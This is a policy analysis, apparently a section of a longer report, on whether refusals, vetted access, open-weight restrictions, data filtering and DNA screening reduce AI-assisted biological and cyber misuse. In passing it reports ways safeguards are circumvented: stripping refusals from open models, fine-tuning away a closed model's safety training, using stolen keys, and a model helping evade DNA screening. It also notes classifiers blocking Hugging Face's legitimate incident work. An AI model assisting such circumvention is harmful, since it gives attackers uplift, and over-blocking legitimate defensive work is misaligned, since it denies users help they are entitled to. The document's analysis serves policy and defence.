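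Apart from one case of unauthorised copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This could mean that the safeguards work. But Fable 5 appeared only in June 2026, near the end of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos has never been open to the general public. Monitoring may also have missed some cases.

Banning an account doesn't reveal what the person does next, unless they come back and the developer notices. The operator of the service that the chikungunya researchers used regained access within days, then set it to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic also banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation tool that it could use without Claude.

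Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusual, and it withheld the names, countries and research methods in the biological ones. It has good reasons for that secrecy, including protecting scientists who may have done nothing wrong. But it also draws policy conclusions from the cases, and in the same document it accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models.

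### Fewer harmful answers and less harm

The world may be safer if a model that once answered most dangerous questions now refuses 99% of them, but a developer who cites this refusal rate would need other evidence to show it.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, July 2026) points out that refusal rates don't show which safeguard was responsible for the refusals or what remains in the answers users receive. The paper uses "uplift" to mean changes in test results, and its comparison doesn't involve people.

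To study the first problem, Mahato added extra filters to existing models. In two combinations that seemed to work well, Claude Opus 4.5 already separated dangerous questions from harmless ones without the filters. On its own, it refused dangerous questions 55.3 percentage points more often than matched harmless ones. One filter added nothing to that gap, and the other reduced it by 4.3 points. Anyone who looked only at the final refusals would have wrongly credited the filters.

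The same model also refused many harmless questions. On 104 new pairs of questions, each with one dangerous and one harmless, it refused 92 of the dangerous questions and 31 of the harmless ones.

The second problem arises because a safeguard can add a warning or remove part of an answer instead of refusing. Mahato tested whether AI judges could recognise when someone had deliberately added or removed the relevant content. They were right 36% to 59% of the time, far below the 90% Mahato had required in advance. The study therefore could not establish that the filters removed dangerous content, and Mahato does not claim that they reduced biological risk.

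This is a small study of experimental filters. Its results don't transfer directly to the classifiers that large developers use, but the reasoning applies more widely. In the Active Site trial, models often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences. Blocking those answers would have raised the refusal rate without protecting anyone.

A safeguard's value also depends on whom it stops. Suppose 100 people ask for dangerous help, and 95 are just curious while five are determined to use it. If a safeguard stops 90 of the curious people and none of the determined ones, it reduces harmful answers by 90% without reducing the danger.

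The drop in harmful answers can also understate how well a safeguard prevents attacks. If an attack requires a model's help at ten points, a safeguard that blocks half of all requests reduces harmful answers by only 50%. But if attackers can't retry, only about one in 1,000 would get help at all ten points.

A randomised trial could test this more directly. Researchers could give one group of novices a model with its public safeguards, a second group the same model without them, and a third only the internet, then compare how many in each group completed a harmless laboratory task that the safeguards treated as dangerous. If the first group did no better than the third, the safeguards would have removed the model's uplift for similar novices. The researchers would have to let participants try to get around the safeguards, as a real attacker would, though paid volunteers might give up sooner.

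## Does giving the strongest models only to vetted users reduce misuse?

A filter on a public model can screen a request, but it can't detect what the user intends to do with the answer. Vetting lets the developer check the user, or more often the user's employer, before any request arrives. Approved users get a stronger model, or the same model with fewer refusals.

Giving a less restricted model only to vetted users almost certainly reduces misuse compared with giving it to everyone, because vetting keeps out nearly all novices and anonymous users. It adds a little risk compared with keeping strict filters on everyone, because some people now get help that nobody outside the company had before. Developers accept that risk because most of the vetted users are scientists and security staff doing useful work.

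### The same weights under two names

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) the same day. According to the news site Infobae, the addendum says that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's main model, and received no further training. The two products differ in what they will answer and who may use them.

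OpenAI measured the difference with a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which it wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Rosalind-6 also scored higher, at 78.3% against 63.3% for Astra, but those scores count refusals as wrong answers. Excluding refused questions, Rosalind-6 got about 86% right and Astra about 89%, though these figures are rough because OpenAI scored the most common of 32 answers to each question. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from refusals, as one would expect from two models that share the same weights.

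Rosalind-6 also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, on OpenAI's own tests of useful work. It scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9%, and 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0%. Astra should be capable of most of this work too, so approved customers mainly gain access to answers that Astra would refuse to give ordinary customers.

The older Rosalind refused only 1.8% of the questions about biological risk, so Rosalind-6 refuses them about five times as often. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the older model as a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, including training not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Rosalind-6 had no such training and presumably inherited some of Astra's tendency to refuse along with its weights.

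OpenAI is treating this hazard as a matter of access. For almost two months before Rosalind-6 appeared, it had been selling the same weights to the public in a version that refused more requests. Cancelling Rosalind-6 would not have removed the dangerous knowledge from the world, or even from OpenAI's public products.

Somebody who gets past Astra's safeguards may obtain roughly what an approved Rosalind customer gets, without applying. The vetting therefore can't protect the public any better than Astra's safeguards do. A developer avoids this problem by keeping the whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although someone could still steal the weights.

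### What OpenAI asks of Rosalind's users

An organisation that applies for Rosalind must show that it has a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use for the model, proper research oversight and the means to control who uses its account. OpenAI also verifies that private applicants are real businesses and runs compliance checks on them. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, public-health preparedness and biodefence.

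Approved customers must give access only to staff who need it, withdraw it when the need ends and guard against insider threats. A qualified person must review Rosalind-6's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. Customers may not share their access with outsiders or build the model into a product for them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of approval, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reading papers and analysing data. It offers only the older Rosalind-5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Organisations that pass a further review for Research can use Rosalind-5.5 with lighter monitoring, and a limited number of them can use Rosalind-6. The most trusted customers therefore get both the most capable model and lighter monitoring than Discovery users. This is reasonable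 if the review works, but a malicious organisation that passed it would benefit from both.

In June, OpenAI described vetted access as the "primary safeguard" for Rosalind-5.5. It did not use the monitors that can block its public models' answers as they are being written, so if an approved user asked for help with a weapon, only the model's training could stop it from answering. Classifiers and specialists could review activity afterwards, and OpenAI could restrict or revoke a customer's access.

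That layer can fail without anyone noticing. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological classifiers off, and the model rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. A developer that removes filters for approved customers needs to test the model without them, because those customers will use it that way.

### Restricted models since April 2026

Mythos Preview was the first of several restricted models. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its flagship model for defensive security work, on 14 April, and the first GPT-Rosalind two days later. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, who thinks developers restrict such models because they are "genuinely worried" about them. OpenAI's reason for restricting Rosalind in particular was unclear, according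 to the article. A spokesperson said only that trusted access let the company offer more capable systems to verified users sooner while managing the risk.

Anthropic has since moved to pairs of products that share a model but have different safeguards. In June it launched Fable 5, which is public and passes many biology questions to a weaker model, and Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public. The arrangement resembles Astra and Rosalind-6 and has the same weakness if someone gets past the public product's safeguards.

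OpenAI has restricted several products in this way:

| Product | Who may use it | For what | How the limits have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Approved security users | Defensive security | Newer cyber models have followed, also restricted |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved life-science organisations | Research and drug discovery | American business customers only until 11 September, then eligible organisations worldwide |
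| GPT-6 Astra with fewer cyber refusals | At first, a small group of testers | Authorised security work | Organisations with OpenAI's higher level of security approval can now apply it to their own systems |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with that approval and a separate one for this model | Authorised searches for software flaws | Still needs both approvals |

Astra was never as exclusive as Mythos. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers received it on 3 September and that other paying customers would follow, but not people on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan. Requiring payment is a poor way to vet users because, although paying leaves a trace, a malicious user can afford a subscription. A shortage of computing capacity or a wish to sell subscriptions would explain the exclusion of free users at least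 as well as a worry about misuse would.

The limits on Astra's cyber functions are more serious. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, has two levels of approval. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, it planned to give the advanced functions to the testers first and then widen access through Blue.

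OpenAI's later rules are tighter than that plan. Under the current terms, Blue users get fewer refusals on less capable models such as GPT-6 Sol, but Astra refuses them less only if their organisation also has Red. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Red is off by default, so an approved employee who asks an ordinary question gets the ordinary safeguards unless Red has been switched on.

A model with fewer refusals also has to behave well when its user is honest. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to test, Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI based its safety test for the model partly on the July attack on Hugging Face, and an approved customer could set off a similar attack by accident.

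### What vetting does to an attacker's chances

Vetting reduces misuse mostly by keeping the number of users small. This example uses invented figures to compare giving a less restricted biology model to everyone with giving it only to vetted scientists.

| | Everyone | Vetted scientists only |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 50,000 |
| Malicious users, at one in ten million | 50 | 0.005 |
| Chance that each of them succeeds | 0.1% | 20% |
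| Expected successful attacks | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Vetting cuts the expected number of attacks by a factor of 50, even though each malicious scientist is 200 times as likely to succeed as a malicious member of the public. The checks can achieve this without detecting anyone's intentions, as long as they keep the group small and it doesn't contain an unusually large share of malicious people.

That condition could fail. If one vetted scientist in 200,000 were malicious, rather than one in ten million, the two columns would be equal. People who want to cause harm have more reason than others to seek access to a model with fewer refusals, so the malicious share could well be higher among applicants than in the general public. However, some malicious scientists would have succeeded without the model, and their attacks don't count as harm caused by giving them access.

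Vetting also makes it harder to stay anonymous. Someone banned from a public model can open another account with a new email address. To get access to Rosalind, the same person would have to set up a convincing company, invent a research programme and pass the business checks, leaving records at each stage. A lone novice is unlikely to manage this. The authorities could also investigate those records later, which may deter people who care about being caught.

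Named customers are easier to hold to account. If an approved laboratory starts asking about subjects far from its stated research, OpenAI can request an explanation, narrow the laboratory's access or end it. OpenAI can do this only if somebody sees the requests, and drug companies have good commercial reasons to keep theirs secret. OpenAI therefore grants approval for its security programme separately from permission to have no data retained. A GPT-6 Cyber customer whose requests OpenAI does not retain must set up a special safety-processing arrangement before using the model.

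Releasing a model to defenders first also gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it to look for them. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI began reporting both to V8's maintainers. Once users install a fix, an attacker with the same model can no longer exploit that flaw against them.

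A head start is probably worth less in biology. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, OpenAI argues that AI should give an advantage to the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It offered Rosalind to vetted developers and American government partners. Better detection or a faster start on a vaccine could save many lives. But a vaccine takes longer to roll out than a software update, because researchers have to test it, manufacturers have to produce it and people have to agree to take it. A lead of a few months may end before the defence is ready.

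### Insiders, stolen accounts and state laboratories

A developer that vets an organisation learns very little about the intentions of each person who works there. Bruce Ivins, the apparent culprit in the anthrax attacks of 2001, worked on vaccines at an American army laboratory. He would probably have passed any check that OpenAI now makes, because his employer had a legitimate mission, his work had an obvious public benefit and he had a good reason to ask about anthrax.

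OpenAI's rules leave much of that problem to its customers, who choose the authorised users and watch for insider threats. A large drug company probably has security staff to do this. In a university laboratory, the job may fall to a professor who has known the person involved for years and wouldn't believe they were a threat.

Requiring a qualified person to review the model's output would catch some careless work. It is a weaker defence against someone who means harm, because they can skip the review and may themselves be the qualified person.

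An attacker may also take over an approved account. If 50,000 people had access and one account in 1,000 were stolen each year, that would be 50 stolen accounts annually. Most thieves would want money or free computing, but a few might look for an account where the model refuses fewer requests. One attacker in Anthropic's misuse report got in with a customer's stolen access key. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses it has approved in advance. A thief with only the key could not use it from home, but one who had broken into the customer's network might be able to.

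Vetting fails more completely if approved users receive the model's weights. Meta gave LLaMA 1 to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Users of Rosalind and GPT-6 Cyber send their requests to computers that OpenAI or its partners control, so a dishonest customer can leak answers but not the model.

State programmes are the hardest to exclude, because they can supply real credentials. From the 1970s the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines. Biopreparat had qualified scientists, proper laboratories and some genuine medical research. A similar organisation could describe a legitimate mission to OpenAI without inventing much. Compliance checks may stop an institute in a country that OpenAI does not serve, but a state can set up a company in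 a country that it does.

The working scientists in Anthropic's report pose a similar problem, because a reviewer might have approved the research most of them were doing. With vetting, Anthropic would at least have learned their names and institutions, which some had concealed. The reviewer would still have had to decide whether work on a mosquito-borne virus for a military institute was defensive, and even people who know each other well disagree about such questions.

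Vetting works best against lone novices, the malicious users whom most biology thresholds describe. It works less well against trained insiders and worst against states. If Nelson and Hersman are right that developers already pay too much attention to the lone virus terrorist, vetting will do little to correct that.

### Who gets left out

When OpenAI released the first version of GPT-Rosalind in April, only American business customers could apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI offered the model to eligible organisations elsewhere nearly five months later. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.

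The academic scheme covers only universities in the United States. A university laboratory in Lima or Nairobi would need a business agreement with OpenAI before it could ask for Rosalind, and would have to pay. Each American laboratory needs its own approval, because having an email address at the same university as an approved department is not enough. Laboratories in the scheme cannot connect the model to their own software through OpenAI's programming interface.

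Independent researchers are worse off. Anyone who applies for Rosalind must have the authority to represent an organisation, so a retired virologist or a scientist between jobs has no obvious way to get access. Many people who find security flaws work as freelancers, but individuals can get only Blue and can't normally apply for Red. Caution is fair because a malicious user could easily pose as one of these people, but some of them are very good at the work.

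Leaving out poorer countries also puts everyone else at risk. A new disease may appear first in a place whose public-health laboratory has no agreement with an American company, and a delay there gives the disease longer to spread. OpenAI has an access route for government bodies, but only for selected ones.

Defenders of vetting can answer that everyone can still use the public model. Astra still answered about 70% of the questions in OpenAI's test of biological risk, and it will help with most ordinary research. They can also argue that without vetting, a cautious company would refuse to answer the remaining questions for anyone, including the American universities and drug companies that now get answers. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the scheme abolished, but a weaker one to a scientist in Nairobi who wants it extended and has to compete with laboratories that already have the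 better tool.

### Who should decide

OpenAI sells Rosalind and decides who is legitimate enough to buy it. It has charged for the model since 5 October, so it earns money from each approval. It could also, in principle, turn away a competitor or a critic. The criteria leave a lot of room for judgment. For its security programme, OpenAI weighs how much an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is usually easier for a large company to show than a small one. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase can't guarantee access to that programme.

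Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose taking the decision about access away from developers. They sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, for exploration and for the strongest frontier models. A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The most worrying of these factors sets the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful autonomous model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Anyone could use the learning tier anonymously, while only vetted organisations could use frontier models, with records kept of who used them.

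Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign the tiers. Developers could do it themselves, which is quick but leaves nobody to check them. Governments could write thresholds into law, which carries more authority but is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international organisation to set common standards.

An independent body would have less to gain from approving or refusing a particular customer, and it could ensure that a laboratory is treated the same way by every company. But a national institute might favour its own country's scientists, and many poorer countries have no such institute. Toh and Jain haven't tested their design, and they acknowledge that tiers don't eliminate misuse. They also want a capability limit above which nobody should build a system, however carefully its developer chooses the users.

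The MIT study of DNA suppliers suggested that written rules are a poor guide to what happens in practice. An outside body could test the vetting directly by inventing 100 companies with plausible websites and staff, applying for access on their behalf and counting the approvals.

If none of the 100 got through, the true rate of wrong approvals would probably be below 3%. At a rate of 3%, an attacker who submitted ten separate applications would still have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one approved, so the developer would need to notice that the ten came from the same attacker. It would also have to keep checking customers after approval, because the test doesn't measure the risk that an honest laboratory later hires someone who would misuse the model.

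## Does restriction help when similar models can be downloaded?

Vetting limits access only to models whose developers require it. If OpenAI denies someone access to Rosalind, they can download another company's model and run it without approval. According to the substitution objection, refusing a malicious user prevents nothing if the same help is available elsewhere. Scientists who are wrongly refused can also switch to another model.

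Refusal rates varied widely in SecureBio's BioTIER test, so a permissive model is easy to find. But a model that answers everything is a poor substitute for a restricted one if its answers are wrong, so the case against restriction depends on how capable the permissive models are.

### How far open models trail

Marshall and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how much later open models reach the same score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

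Neither figure measures how much help a model gives with dangerous biology, but a test by the non-profit SaferAI comes closer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

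The gap also changes from month to month. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI with an open-weight model in early 2025, fell behind when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and then nearly caught up. The gap varies by task too. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

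These lags date from a period when developers sold most of their best models to the public. Withholding models might lengthen the lag beyond four months, because some competitors improve their own models by training on the outputs of stronger ones. Nobody knows how much longer it would be, since open-weight developers also make their own advances.

### RAND's tests of open-weight models

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist at RAND, and her colleagues tested several open-weight models for biological risk. In a RAND interview, Guerra said that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable malicious users could obtain such a model and remove its refusals.

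The finding about capabilities calls for some caution because written biology tests have become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. An open model and a closed one could therefore score the same on the easy tasks but differ on the difficult ones.

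The finding about safeguards is harder to dismiss. It means that even careful training of an open model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against anyone willing to undo it.

It is less clear how many people could do this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, argues that running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from those models should come mainly from well-resourced users. That is somewhat reassuring about novices, but once one person has altered a model and shared it, others can download the altered copy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models without refusals, though many of these are probably small models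 or near-duplicates.

A novice may not need powerful hardware either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that cloud companies will run open-weight models for their customers. These customers give up some privacy, because the company could monitor their requests as a closed developer does. Removing a model's refusals can also make it perform worse, so the altered copy may be further behind closed models than the original was.

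Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on the long path to carrying out an attack, and she does not claim that any of these models would enable one. RAND's study is strong evidence that refusals on open models are weak, but much weaker evidence about how many more people could make a weapon.

### What a delay is worth

If open models catch up within months, restricting a closed model buys time. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much misuse it prevents in that time:

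Attempts prevented = A₁ × u₁ + A₂ × u₂ + … + A_T × u_T

A is the number of misuse attempts each month that depend on the restricted ability, u is the share of those attempts for which no other model would work, and T is the number of months until an equivalent model is available. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity A and u stay the same every month.

| Situation | Attempts per month | Share with no substitute | Months until an equivalent | Attempts prevented |
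|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models are clearly worse at this task | 10 | 80% | 4 | 32 |
| The same, but they take a year to catch up | 10 | 80% | 12 | 96 |
| An older open model is good enough for most attackers | 10 | 20% | 4 | 8 |
| An equivalent is already available | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why the average lag can mislead. Open models are four months behind in both the first and third rows, but the restriction prevents only a quarter as many attempts in the third because most attackers there don't need the best model. Someone who wants help with phishing emails probably has plenty of substitutes, while someone looking for unknown flaws in a well-protected browser may have none.

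The formula also doesn't account for the attackers who will wait rather than give up. Suppose all 32 attempts in the first row take place after four months instead, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.32 with or without the restriction, so the restriction only postpones them.

But if defences improve during the delay, and the chance of success has fallen to 0.25% by the time the attackers get their model, the expected number of successful attacks drops to 0.08. The delay has then prevented three-quarters of the harm, even though the number of attempts is the same.

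A short delay can help a lot in computer security. If a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws in common software and the makers fix 800 of them within four months, an attacker who later downloads an equivalent model finds only 200 left. This works only if defenders get access to the model first and users install the fixes. Four months of warning helps much less in biology, where defences take longer to put in place.

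Restricting every new model can also reduce risk. Suppose the yearly harm from models available to attackers doubles each year. If every new ability reached them four months late, the harm would be about 21% lower than with immediate release, since 2 to the power of −⅓ is about 0.79. With a one-year lag, it would be 50% lower. A permanent four-month lag is therefore useful, but the harm would still double each year.

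### The dispute over open weights

If downloadable models weaken every restriction on closed ones, governments could restrict the downloadable models too. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. CBS News reports that the signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

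The attack on Hugging Face that month supports them. When the company investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly classified its work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A vetting programme could have given its staff a closed model with fewer refusals, but only if they had applied in advance.

Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, did not sign, replied in a blog post a few days later. He disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". The arguments also match commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

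The best reason to keep the most capable models closed is that release can't be undone. A developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can still publish it a year later, and only that year's benefits are lost. When the danger is uncertain, this difference favours waiting, provided somebody uses the time to find out more.

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restriction can backfire. If people lose access to open models and get no supervised alternative, Gomes warns, they will move to unofficial channels or to providers in countries with less oversight. The authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and that use would not necessarily be safer.

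Suppose 100 malicious users use a monitored model, and monitoring catches 40% of them. If a new restriction drives 30 of them to unmonitored models, the developer catches 28 people instead of 40. The restriction may still be worthwhile if the 30 get much worse help, but the 12 additional users who escape detection are a drawback.

Gomes's evidence for this kind of displacement is indirect. He cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not what someone planning an attack would do.

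He is more persuasive about who would lose from a ban. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips that AI models need, and very few can train a frontier model. For most of the others, an open model that runs on ordinary servers is the main way to have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. The laboratory in Nairobi that can't get Rosalind is in this position.

Gomes proposes controlling the hardware instead of limiting who can download a model. Chips would verify what they were running, large unverified jobs would face limits, and an international body somewhat like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee the system. He acknowledges that removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that a limit on large jobs would not stop it. Small models also run on consumer computers that people already own, and new chips would not affect those computers.

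A ban in one country would have limited effect. Sophie notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that even Meta, long the strongest supporter of open weights, recently kept its most capable model closed, while Chinese companies continue to publish theirs. She sets out four levels of American intervention. The first three would apply only if the government concluded that open models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standardised tests.

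A developer that keeps its model closed delays attackers less when other developers are close behind. Suppose three companies would publish an equivalent of a restricted model after four, five and nine months. If only the first keeps its model closed, attackers get an equivalent one month later than they otherwise would, and if the first two do, five months later. An agreement among the few leading open-weight developers could therefore delay attackers much longer than any of them could alone.

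*Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle position, in which a model's openness would depend on how safe its developer had shown it to be. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly calls for extra caution with open models at lower levels of ability than with closed ones, because developers can't add protection to open models later. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, is an obvious test case because it made the model that refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks.

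Any such scheme needs developers to test models as an attacker would use them. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained versions of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and cyber tasks. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold for biology. The result was a reasonable argument for release at the time, but somebody may later find a better way to draw dangerous abilities out of the same weights.

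Few developers do anything similar. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the testing practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

### Safeguards that survive a download

A safeguard on an open model has to work even when users try to remove it. Refusal training does this poorly because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights and only trains the model not to share it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out of the model. To restore it, someone has to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which usually takes far more computation than removing refusal training.

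Earlier studies of language models suggested that a developer could weaken a model in one subject and leave the rest largely intact, whereas the Frontier Model Forum warned that filtering tends to remove useful biology too. In October 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported results for protein models similar to those of the earlier studies. Filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily last after further training.

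That weakness matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model's weights. If filtering raised the cost of restoring a dangerous ability from $100 to $50,000 (invented figures), it would stop most individuals but barely hinder a state. And if anyone paid the $50,000 and posted the resulting model online, everyone else could get the ability without paying that cost.

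A developer who filters training data has to choose what to leave out before training begins, and would have to retrain the model to correct a serious mistake. A filtered language model could still read a scientific paper that its user gave it. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* calls filtering promising but says it is at an early stage and has been tested only at small scale.

Researchers are also trying to make weights resist tampering. Guerra calls this the ideal but says it is unclear whether anyone will achieve it. She adds that closed models can be tampered with too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the service that lets customers adapt it. The developer of a closed model at least has a chance to notice the tampering and withdraw the service.

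### Biological design tools

Refusals, vetting and filters on chatbots do not restrict the separate models that biologists use to design or analyse proteins, genes and other biological parts. These models learn mostly from biological data, and many produce genetic or protein sequences rather than text. They are smaller than chatbots, which makes them easier to train, share and alter, and their developers usually publish the weights.

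Only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. About 23% of the best-performing tools have a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Roughly one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore has a high potential for misuse and is free for anyone to download.

The tools are improving quickly. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) mentions an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and scientists had to make them in a laboratory. The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus in at least one simple case, which is still a long way from designing a human disease.

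Biological design tools require programming skills and enough knowledge of biology to judge the output, which until recently limited who could use them. Chatbots could lower that barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models can already take the first steps in using such tools, and they recommend testing whether agents can go on to produce designs. If agents can, restricting the strongest chatbots would also keep some people from using the design tools, until open models became good enough to replace those chatbots.

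Safeguards for text don't transfer well to biological sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, a test in which a language model's refusals poorly predicted the potential risk of the protein sequences it wrote. A model could refuse an alarming question but write a worrying sequence in response to an ordinary one. The review also notes that hidden marks in a model's weights, which could help investigators trace a copy to its source, can disappear when someone alters the model.

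Restricting biological data may be more practical than restricting tools that are already public. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND wants protection for biological datasets as well as the tools, even though both contribute to medical progress. Guerra cites human genome data as a precedent. Scientists with a legitimate purpose can apply to use it, and privacy rules keep it from everyone else. This approach would work best for new and unusually dangerous data, because nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of laboratories have already copied.

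### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

Someone who builds a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA or RNA and usually orders it from a supplier. The supplier can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. It can do this whether the customer got advice from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook.

In the risk chain example where a model helped with production, the expected toll was 800 deaths a year. If screening reduced the share of attackers who obtained materials from 20% to 2%, the expected toll would fall to 80, even though every attacker still had the model.

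Screening has a similar problem, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. In the MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order they should have questioned. Even if 36 of the 38 screened properly, a patient attacker could still look for the other two. Rules that cover every supplier are therefore much more useful than good practice at most of them.

Lists also miss threats that haven't been added to them. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it says today's AI is still considerably short of that. For now, lists should catch many attempts to copy known pathogens, which is the threat that worries OpenAI most. But SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that models may help people disguise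 dangerous orders, so suppliers will have to keep testing their screening.

Suppliers could also ask customers for a record of how they arrived at a design. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends checking such records before DNA synthesis. An attacker could forge a record, but a missing one would at least give the supplier a reason to look more closely.

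Screening is one part of a wider strategy that RAND (2026) published in August. Its nine measures fall into four groups:

| Aim | Number of measures | What they include | Do they work against someone with a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; vetted access to sensitive systems | Only if the safeguards survive tampering |
| Control materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | Yes |
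| Detect misuse early | 2 | Monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs between companies and governments | Partly, because nobody monitors a model on a private computer |
| Respond and find the culprit | 3 | Early warning of outbreaks; tracing an attack to its source; rapid treatment and control | Yes |

Sharing warnings could catch people whom no single company would notice. A banned account, a rejected DNA order and an unusual equipment purchase may each look harmless to the company that handles it, but together they might justify a visit from the police. Sharing warnings would also flag innocent scientists, for the same reason that classifiers do, so people would need to review the alerts.

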